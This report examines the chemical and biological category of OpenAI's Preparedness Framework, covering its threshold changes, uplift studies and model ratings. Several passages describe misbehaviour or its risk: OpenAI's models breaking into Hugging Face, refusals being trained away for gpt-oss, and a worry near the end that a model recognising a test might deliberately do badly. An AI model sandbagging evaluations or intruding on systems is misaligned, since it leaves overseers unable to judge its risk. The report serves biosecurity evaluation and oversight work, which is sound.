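# The chemical and biological threat category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

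## What does the chemical and biological category measure, and what does each level require?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing new AI models for certain dangerous abilities and deciding what protections each model needs. OpenAI published it as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said the framework was meant for identifying progress in capability and planning what the company would do as new capabilities emerged. The 2025 version covers three areas, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

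A model's rating in the biological and chemical category reflects how much the model could help somebody make a weapon, whether or not anybody is likely to try. The rating determines how tightly OpenAI must guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), which safeguards the model needs before release and, at the top of the scale, which it needs during training. The framework covers only severe harm, which since 2025 has meant thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

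### Four levels, then two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a single four-step scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds and a narrower category. The table paraphrases both.

| Level | December 2023 beta (CBRN) | April 2025 version (biological and chemical) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines. | No such level |
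| Medium | The model gives existing experts meaningfully better help towards creating a known threat. | No such level |
| High | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, OR its help enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat. | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. |
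| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, OR its help enables anyone at all to create a known CBRN threat, OR with suitable equipment it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel CBRN threat without human intervention. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, OR with suitable equipment it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. |

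In both versions, the standard for "highly dangerous" is a new agent comparable to those the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) places in Class A, which combine high mortality with easy transmission. OpenAI says the toll of such an agent could be in the millions.

The 2025 version also has a general rule for sorting capabilities. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. This is why known threats now fall under High and novel ones under Critical.

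OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the biological results as the indicator for the whole category. These tests might therefore miss a model that is unusually strong only in chemistry.

### The terms of the High threshold

The 2025 text defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The beta gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example of basic training, but the 2025 text has no example, so it is somewhat unclear how much laboratory experience a novice may already have.

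"Known" threats are agents and weapons that people have already made or described. The threshold reflects a concern that non-state groups would carry out biological or chemical attacks more often, using methods that until now required more skill than they had.

The help must also be "counterfactual", which means that the novice could not have managed as well without it. This difference is usually called uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what they could do without it. Uplift is different from how much the model knows. Suppose a hundred people who read music but have never tuned a piano each get an out-of-tune upright, a tuning lever and every manual and website that existed in 2021. Twenty of them succeed. Another hundred get the same things plus an AI model. If twenty succeed again, the model has provided no uplift, even if it could pass a written exam for piano technicians,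 because the manuals already covered that material. If sixty succeed, the uplift is forty in a hundred. Much of it probably comes from help that a manual cannot give, such as working out from a beginner's clumsy description which string is off and why the pin keeps slipping. Practical skill of this sort, which is hard to write down and which people learn by doing, is called tacit knowledge.

OpenAI outlined comparisons of this type in the beta's sample scorecard, using placeholder figures. In one, biologists with doctorates and undergraduates with some coursework attempt a written planning task, with either a search engine alone or a search engine and the model. Writing a plan is different from creating anything, so the 2025 version lists wet-lab studies, in which people do the physical work, among the optional "deep dives" that can supplement its automated tests.

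The text requires "meaningful" assistance but gives no number for how large the uplift must be. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commentator on AI companies' safety policies, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. A model that enabled 0.01% of novices might never produce a detectable effect in a trial with a few dozen participants, but it could still matter if enough people used it.

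The last element is the baseline for comparison, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The beta had compared models at the Low level with "existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines, a standard that changes as new tools appear. Once capable chatbots count as existing resources, each new model adds only a little to the one before, and these small gains could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model looking like a large advance. A fixed baseline prevents this and makes the 2025 threshold stricter in this respect, since a model can be High while adding almost nothing to what a competitor already sells.

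OpenAI assesses all of this on a special version of the model, because it trains its public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal hides what the model could have done. The beta called for tests on a "pre-mitigation" model, one without such safeguards, including copies that OpenAI had trained further for the particular misuse. The 2025 text drops the term but still has testers use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

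### What moved between the versions

The removal of the Medium level is the most visible change, but it probably matters least for safeguards. OpenAI explained that Low and Medium "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work, and the beta framework supports this, since its release restrictions and extra security began at High. The change did remove a public warning. Under the beta, a model that gave experts real help with known threats but did little for novices was rated Medium, and OpenAI gave its o1 model that rating in 2024. Today the same finding would only place a model somewhere below High.

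Under the 2023 beta, a model that enabled an expert to develop any novel threat was rated High, and one that enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat was rated Critical. The 2025 version keeps only the second criterion, so helping an expert develop a less dangerous novel threat no longer meets either threshold. For example, a model might be able to guide a trained virologist to a new but not very dangerous agent, yet be of little use to beginners. Under the beta, OpenAI would have had to reduce that model's risk to Medium before releasing it. Since April 2025, such a model has fallen below High, and the category has required no safeguards for it.

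The narrower rule can be defended, since a weak novel agent might not cause harm on the scale that the framework covers, and few people have the expertise to use such help. But the beta explained that it included weak novel threats because they are a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences may not exist. Experts also have tacit knowledge that novices lack, so a model may well become useful to experts first, in which case the beta's rule would have applied earlier. OpenAI listed this change neither in the 2025 change log nor in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* still names help to "highly skilled actors" as a danger, alongside help to people with minimal expertise.

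Critical also became narrower. Under the beta, a model that enabled a person with no training to create a known threat was Critical. It is now High, because the Critical definition no longer includes "anyone", and OpenAI may keep developing it under the High rules. The automation clause used to cover all CBRN threats but now covers only biological ones, so a system that could carry out the whole synthesis of a chemical weapon by itself no longer meets the wording of Critical. It could still be High if it enabled a novice to make such weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz already thought the beta's Critical thresholds in general were too high when he reviewed it in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

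OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the category and made them a Research Category, its term for an area that it studies without rating every model. The company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The obstacle here seems to be measurement. OpenAI argues that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. These arguments apply better to nuclear weapons than to radiological ones, which OpenAI calls a related but distinct risk and discusses only briefly. The beta would have rated a model High, and held up its release, if it could help a trained person create a radiological threat. The 2025 version has no threshold for such a model and provides only for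 OpenAI to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

### The release rules

Under the beta framework, each model had two scores. The pre-mitigation score guided security measures. The post-mitigation score came from running the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. Restricting access to trusted parties was one possible mitigation.

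Since 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This rule is not necessarily looser than the beta's, because the meaning of High has changed. Under the beta, OpenAI could also release a model with dangerous underlying abilities if its score with safeguards in place fell to Medium. The rating now describes the ability itself and stays High however good the safeguards are. OpenAI called the old method of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". A model that refuses every test question will score low, but that score shows little about what happens when a determined user gets round the refusals.

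OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report in place of the second score. It has to show that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time if they do, or that only trustworthy people have access. The report can give fuller evidence than a score, but it leaves more to judgement because the framework sets no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses the report and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

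If a model is rated High in the biological and chemical category, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development, but safeguards against misuse are required only before external deployment. A Critical rating requires those safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must also halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified a Critical standard of protection. The 2025 framework does not include that standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

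One provision partly offsets the fixed 2021 baseline. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements. This could reduce the protection required for a model without changing its rating. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

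### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again, for two reasons related to cybersecurity. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it had evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but included no new thresholds and no date.

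No successor to the April 2025 framework appears to have come out by the end of November 2026, so the right-hand column of the table still holds. When OpenAI confirmed Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 framework, and the update that was supposed to come before any Critical model had not come out. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), an essay of 30 November proposed capability thresholds, but these were standards for the whole industry, based on a general measure of model ability, and none were specific to biology or chemistry.

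OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, comes closest to a third set of definitions. It has three CBRN tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the 2025 definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, while Tier 1 includes both models that offer nothing beyond a search engine and models that give experts minor uplift. The document also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI says it will continue to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

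## Why was o1 rated Medium, and did its tests rule out High?

OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The company released a preview in September 2024 and the full model in December, and rated both Medium under the 2023 levels. It judged that they could help experts with a known threat but could not enable a novice to create one. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, but the evidence for the second is weaker, and part of the reasoning behind it relies on an experiment with an older model, GPT-4.

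### The GPT-4 experiment

The study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants. Fifty had biology doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. Everyone completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

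GPT-4 raised the experts' mean accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI checked these differences with one-sided t-tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the expected direction. Because making more comparisons increases the chance of finding an apparent effect by luck, OpenAI also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. OpenAI did not state that number, but five measures, five tasks and two groups would make fifty comparisons, with a cut-off of 0.1% for each. None of the differences was significant after the correction. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, without the correction, would have been significant.

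Gary Marcus, professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the correction had hidden a real effect. He wrote that researchers use it to guard against searching through many possible effects with no prior hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, which was whether the model makes people more accurate. He also looked at how many people scored at least eight out of ten. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, which he compared to five coins all landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it.

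Marcus is right about the correction, but his other figures are weaker. The same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent, as coin flips would be. The four-to-one gap among high scorers is also small. If the five high scorers were split at random between two equal groups, a result at least this favourable to GPT-4 would occur about one time in six.

OpenAI accepted part of this argument in the study itself. It wrote that standard statistical methods guard against false alarms, but that in this field a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. It also wrote that groups of this size could reveal only very large effects, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find information.

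The result for students is weaker evidence about novices than it seems. The students used the public version of GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals, while the experts had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended. The study tested only written answers, but OpenAI found that dangerous information was already easy to find online and inferred that access to a laboratory and practical expertise were more likely obstacles.

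### GPT-4o and the Low rating

OpenAI repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, its main model in mid-2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and ratings, describes a comparison in which experts and novices answered questions using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of Low. OpenAI explained only that GPT-4o did not advance the relevant capabilities enough to reach Medium.

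OpenAI published the results in a graph without commentary. Stein-Perlman (2024), in a post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, observed that the model clearly improved users' performance, which OpenAI had not mentioned. Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later read the graph as showing that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. If so, the Low rating is hard to reconcile with its definition, which described a model about as useful as existing resources. Perhaps OpenAI gave that rating because it did not think better answers on a written test would translate into a greater ability to create a threat, but it never said how large a gain would have meant Medium.

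### The evidence behind o1's rating

The first Medium rating in this category came a month later. In its *o1 System Card*, which covered o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, OpenAI wrote that the models met the Medium threshold because they could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat. It said they did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". The Safety Advisory Group also rated the versions with safeguards Medium, to be cautious.

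In December, OpenAI (2024) repeated this reasoning almost word for word for the full o1, with a longer list of tests. The table gives o1's main chemical and biological results. "Unsafeguarded" means the pre-mitigation model.

| Test | Who or what took part | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the five stages | Unsafeguarded o1, with another model marking | GPT-4o | Good on four stages, often well above GPT-4o; poor on ideation |
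| Paired answers | Unsafeguarded o1, with 46 biology experts as judges for all models | Top-scoring answers from experts with the internet | o1 preferred 75% of the time for accuracy, 69% for ease of understanding and 80% for ease of execution |
| A week of using the model | Six biology experts | Their own view of what the internet offers | All six found o1 significantly useful |
| Computer work of a laboratory assistant | o1 as an agent | Other OpenAI models | 83% on one task, 0% on two |
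| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | o1 with safeguards | GPT-4o | 59%, which is 18 points above GPT-4o |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | o1 | 19 scientists with doctorates | Below the experts' median (42%) and consensus (57%) |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers about protocols | o1 | Published expert average of 38.4% | 33–34% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | o1 | Expert median of 57%, consensus of 80% | Above the median, below the consensus |
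| Tacit knowledge, 50 open-ended questions | o1 | GPT-4o | At least 11 points above GPT-4o |
| Design of novel weapons, 34 scenarios | Unsafeguarded o1, with outside chemistry and biosecurity experts | Existing resources | 22 scenarios rated Medium, 12 Low |

The paired answers and the week-long trial are the best support for Medium. In the paired comparisons, judges usually preferred o1's answers to some of the best that experts had written with internet access. In the trial, all six experts said the model sped up their searches, and two said it helped significantly with information they would not have found online. The trial had no control group and the model sometimes gave wrong details, but both tests concerned expert users and known threats, as the Medium definition did.

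The 34 scenarios address one of the two routes to High under the beta framework, which is helping an expert develop a novel threat. The experts came from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences. They found that o1 summarised the literature well but did not add significantly to existing resources when it came to designs that were both novel and feasible. Their ratings are subjective, but they are a direct reason to place o1 below High on this route.

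OpenAI reviewed radiological and nuclear threats separately. Nine specialists, who had passed a quiz on the framework's risk levels, held 42 conversations with the unsafeguarded model and rated 32 Low and 10 Medium. Four conversations were first rated High, but further reviewers lowered those ratings. OpenAI rated the released model Low for these threats after it refused all the Medium and High prompts. Refusals thus lowered this rating, although the Safety Advisory Group had not let them lower the overall CBRN rating. OpenAI used no classified information and said that a full assessment would need the US Department of Energy.

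None of the tests OpenAI described for o1 had novice participants. The case that o1 did not reach High by the other route, enabling people with only basic training, therefore depended on tests of the model alone and on the statement about laboratory skills.

### Righetti's argument

In the months after o1-preview came out, Righetti argued that a test used as a substitute for helping a novice in the laboratory can rule out High only if it is clearly easier than that task and the model clearly fails it. A model that fails an easier test probably cannot do the laboratory task. Passing the easier test, or failing one harder than the task, leaves the question open.

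OpenAI was developing hands-on laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released o1-preview before reporting any results. In their place, Righetti looked at the three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI had used as proxies for laboratory help:

- ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, asks how to correct faulty laboratory protocols. It is probably easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been informative. The final o1-preview scored 81%, while FutureHouse's human experts had scored about 79% with internet access.
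- Gryphon Scientific's test covers tacit knowledge about biological threats. A near-final o1-preview scored up to 69%, and OpenAI gave no expert score. Righetti thought the model might already match experts, since difficult question sets often contain errors that keep anyone from a perfect score.
- Cloning Scenarios, also from FutureHouse, asks about the outcome of multi-step work with DNA. Here o1-preview scored about 39%, against 60% for experts and 20% for guessing. But FutureHouse wrote the test to see whether models could assist professional researchers, so a model might fail it and still be useful to a beginner.

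o1-preview did not clearly fail the two tests that could have ruled out High, and the test it did fail was a poor measure of whether it could help a novice. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether the model was High, and doubted that OpenAI could either.

He also pointed out that the model had answered alone and in one attempt, while a novice using it could break a problem into parts and check the answers. On OpenAI's long written questions, GPT-4o seemed to score about 0% by itself, although novices who used it had reached 50–70%. That comparison is not very reliable, because OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two tests. He also worried that o1-preview had lacked the specialised software that experts use for cloning problems, but he cited a pilot study in which the US AI Safety Institute supplied such tools and found no clear effect on the cloning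 test.

### What would have ruled High out?

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Righetti publicly, but its December tests bear on his argument. The new expert scores for the tacit-knowledge test partly confirmed his suspicion, since every model beat the median expert, though none reached the experts' consensus score. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, however, o1 performed about as well as a later model, o3-mini, which scored 23% with its safeguards, roughly half the experts' median. Correcting glaring errors in common protocols is plausibly easier than coaching a beginner through a whole project, so o1's low score is the strongest evidence in the December report against a High rating.

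The BioLP-Bench results weaken that argument. The format is similar, but o1 came within about five points of the average expert. The benchmark's creator responded to Righetti's analysis by saying that models with similar ProtocolQA scores could differ by a factor of two on BioLP-Bench, and that the tests might not measure what people assume. Righetti replied that BioLP-Bench might simply be harder, because experts and o1-preview both scored about half as well on it. The creator agreed that the o1 results looked consistent, but added that his experts were graduate students, while FutureHouse had used scientists with doctorates. The BioLP-Bench "expert level" may therefore be lower than FutureHouse's.

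If o1 had clearly failed several easy tests, despite having good tools and a person to guide it, a High rating would have been unlikely. A laboratory trial comparing novices with and without o1 would have given more direct evidence. But even if none of thirty novices using o1 had succeeded, the true success rate could still have been almost 10%.

OpenAI's statement about laboratory skills does not fill this gap. It is plausible, and the GPT-4 study gives it some support, since dangerous information was easy to find while biological attacks remained rare. But a model does not have to replace a skill if it can help someone learn it. OpenAI needed to test whether such help is enough for a beginner, and instead assumed the answer. The Medium rating may well have been correct, but OpenAI's published tests did not rule out High for novices.

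### o3-mini and deep research

The next model, o3-mini, was also rated Medium, in January 2025. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave the same explanation with the word "yet" added, saying that creating a threat required laboratory skills that the models "cannot yet replace". The unsafeguarded model did so well on the long written questions that OpenAI thought the test was reaching saturation, the point at which it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. The model also reached the expert average on BioLP-Bench.

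Deep research, released in February 2025, combined an early version of the o3 model with extensive web browsing. On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it, above the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates (63%). On open-ended ProtocolQA it scored 28%, still well below the median expert. Signature Science's experts found it meaningfully better than o1 at generating novel ideas, but its answers were still not both novel and technically feasible. It did not reach High in any of 31 design scenarios.

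OpenAI rated deep research Medium because it could help experts, and this time left out the claim about laboratory skills. The *Deep research System Card* warned that several tests showed OpenAI's models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". OpenAI expected them to gain that ability in the near future, and said it was intensifying work on safeguards and building harder tests.

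A separate group of experts judged that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by deep research. They based this on the test results and limited use of the model. Their conclusion does not rule out the model enabling more capable novices, or giving an average one substantial but incomplete help.

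## Why has OpenAI treated its strongest models as High since July 2025?

OpenAI released the full o3 model in April 2025 and still rated it below High. In June it announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It conceded that its ratings relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. But it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be, so it was putting them in place while still investing in laboratory studies with novices.

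OpenAI gave its first High rating a month later to ChatGPT agent, which was released on 17 July and combined deep research with tools for operating a web browser and running code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and was treating it as High as a precaution. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in August for the same reason.

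### What changed with ChatGPT agent

The test results had barely changed. A version of ChatGPT agent without refusal training did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. Every model tested beat the average human score of 40%, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low. On open-ended ProtocolQA, the agent scored higher than any earlier model but below the median expert. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3 with browsing, just above that median, but lowered the figure after removing more questions whose answers the model could find online.

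Outside testers saw a clearer difference. Eight staff from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found the agent roughly level with o3 except on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources, where it got four of ten hard questions right and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the model and thought it would most help graduate students with laboratory experience. They said undergraduates would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set back even somewhat experienced users by months. They were more worried about a persistent, resourceful novice.

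OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it argued that several improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. The fixed 2021 baseline addresses the same problem.

The decision reversed the burden of proof. OpenAI had rated o1 Medium without showing that it could not help novices, relying partly on the claim that a model cannot replace laboratory skills. OpenAI was about as uncertain about ChatGPT agent, but this time it treated the uncertainty as a reason for the higher rating. This answers much of Righetti's complaint about o1, since OpenAI no longer acts as if it has ruled out High when it cannot. But outsiders learn less about the model from a precautionary rating, which could mean that the model is dangerous or only that OpenAI's tests can no longer show that it is safe.

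### The exception for gpt-oss

OpenAI did not treat gpt-oss as High. It published the weights of these two models in August 2025, the same week it released GPT-5. Published weights cannot be recalled, and users can train away the refusals. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI trained away the refusals in a copy of the larger model and trained it further for biological misuse. The copy still performed worse than o3, which was below High, so OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was also below High.

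That test is sensible, but its conclusion depends on o3's rating being correct. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated that both o3 and gpt-oss may have met the definition of High. If he is right about o3, the comparison doesn't show that gpt-oss was below High. OpenAI also had more reason for caution with gpt-oss than with ChatGPT agent, which it could monitor and withdraw. But a High rating would have been very hard to reconcile with publishing the weights, whereas for a hosted model it mainly meant adding safeguards.

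### The ratings since April 2025

| Model | Date | Rating | Stated reason or finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Close to the threshold but not over it |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as High | Precaution, because small gains add up |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Below High | A copy trained for misuse performed worse than o3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Treated as High | Precaution, again without definitive evidence |
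| GPT-5.5 | First half of 2026 | Treated as High | Rating carried over to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | Treated as High | Test results met the High threshold and fell below Critical |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Mid-2026 | Treated as High | Same rating for all three, including the cheapest |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Over the High threshold, below Critical |
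| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 30 October 2026 | High | Over the High threshold on three of four tests, after an adjustment for refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | High | OpenAI "determined" that both meet the threshold |

OpenAI's wording became firmer in 2026. GPT-Rosalind is a series of models for biology and drug research, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) still refers to "treating" the launch as High, but it reports that OpenAI's biological and chemical tests "met our threshold for High capability", with no caveat about definitive evidence. OpenAI used the word "treating" again for the GPT-5.6 family. By November it said it had determined GPT-6.2's rating.

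The evidence for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 came from six tests of the model working alone, so the firmer wording was not based on a demonstration that novices could do more with it. By Righetti's reasoning, high scores on such tests are a good reason for precaution but do not show that a model meets a definition based on what novices can create.

### The recurring tests

Four of the six tests recur in OpenAI's 2026 reports on its biology models. The other two, on protein and DNA design, cover more advanced work. OpenAI's thresholds for High are "indicative", meaning that a score above one supports the rating but doesn't settle it. OpenAI usually bases these thresholds on how well human experts did.

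| Test | What it measures | Threshold or expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Finding and fixing serious errors that the test's makers put into 108 common published protocols | Experts' median of 42% and consensus of 54% (57% in the o1 report) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using 52 unpublished protocols with three questions each | Threshold of 36.4%, the 80th percentile of a group of experts |
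| Biorisk knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge across the five stages of making a biological threat | Threshold of 80%, equal to the experts' consensus score |
| Virology troubleshooting | Finding likely causes of failed virology experiments, where several answers may be right | Average human score of 40% on the earlier version |

TroubleshootingBench is the most direct response to the weaknesses of the earlier tests. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps if they had started from a published method. They then invented realistic mistakes and described the failed result. A model cannot look these answers up, and the mistakes are subtler than those in ProtocolQA. OpenAI also used the biorisk knowledge test for o1, but called it tacit knowledge.

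All four use written questions that include the details an expert thought relevant. A novice at the bench may not notice that a culture looks wrong, or may leave out an important detail when describing it. A model that beats the experts on TroubleshootingBench could therefore be less useful to a beginner than its score suggests. But a beginner can also ask follow-up questions and send photographs, and a test with one short answer does not measure how much that helps.

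### GPT-Rosalind-6 and the problem of refusals

When a model refuses some test questions, OpenAI has to decide how to score the refusals, and that choice can change whether the result crosses the threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers the same four tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the biorisk knowledge questions. OpenAI let it try each question 32 times and took its most frequent answer, which gave a score of 78.3%, just under the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training might be hiding, the score rose to 85.0%.

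The adjusted score is not simply the sum of 78.3 and 9.4, which would be 87.7. This is probably because the model attempts each question repeatedly, and counting refusals as correct raises the score only if it changes the most frequent answer from wrong to right. Suppose that on one question the model is right 20 times, refuses nine times and is wrong three times. Its most frequent answer is already right, so counting the refusals as correct doesn't change the result. Suppose that on another question it is right eight times, gives the same wrong answer 13 times and refuses 11 times. Counting the refusals as correct raises the number of correct attempts from eight to 19, so the question is now scored as right.

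The true figure probably lies between the two. The lower score counts every refusal as wrong, even if the model knew the answer, while the higher one counts every refusal as correct. Refusals account for the 6.7-point gap, and the model would need to get only about a quarter of those questions right to reach the 80% threshold, so its true score is probably above it.

Infobae reported that GPT-6 Astra and the biology version have the same weights, and that OpenAI had done no further training for the latter. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, 15 points lower than the biology version. Without an adjustment, Astra's stricter refusals would make it seem to know much less biology than a model with the same weights.

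GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High threshold on three of the four tests when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI cautioned that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess whether a model could cause biological harm.

### Why not Critical?

To argue that a model is below Critical, OpenAI has to consider both whether it could help experts develop novel threats and whether it could fully automate the work. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied on specialists from Signature Science, who tried to get help with novel designs from a version without safeguards. They rated none of the attempts Critical and, as with o1, found that the model added little when a design had to be both new and feasible.

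For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI added the two design tests. In one, the model must pick out working proteins from very similar candidates that do not work, and OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the level for concern. The other compares DNA sequences designed by the model with those from a free program. The model would have to win 80% of the comparisons to show significant ability, and it fell far short. This result is evidence of a real limit, but an expert could use the free program for the design and the model for other parts of the work.

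OpenAI tried further approaches with GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its account of them. Two experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to see whether a version without safeguards would suggest dangerous ideas. They reported that it "shows weakness" at this and struggled to combine known concepts into new scenarios. However, the exercise imitated an adversary without specialised knowledge, while the Critical definition concerns an expert. A model with few ideas of its own could still greatly help someone who already had one.

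To test automation, a company called Sequitur Research ran a simulation in which Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, with no guidance once it had started. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for this test, so it could not have determined from even a very good result whether the model was near Critical.

Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model did slightly worse on the High-level tests and slightly better overall on the Critical-level ones. He doubted that it deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also described mixed changes rather than a distinct step up in biological capability. These findings make a sudden jump to Critical less likely, but they do not show how far the model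 is from that level.

### Do high scores mean real risk?

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had also acted as a precaution in May 2025, when it activated stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model and called the step "precautionary and provisional". *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, starts from that decision. Ho and Berg were sceptical of the question sets that companies mostly relied on, because strong models quickly reach near-maximum scores on them and they leave out much of the practical difficulty. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) also examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of actual risk.

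The main disagreement is over how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse. In work published by RAND, an American research institute, in December 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reject the assumption that making a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge. They argue that people can put the important steps into words, and that people without formal training have carried out difficult technical projects before. On this view, OpenAI's early ratings were too low, because OpenAI assumed that a model could not help people overcome a lack of practical skill. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from their laboratory experience at SecureBio. They say the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills.

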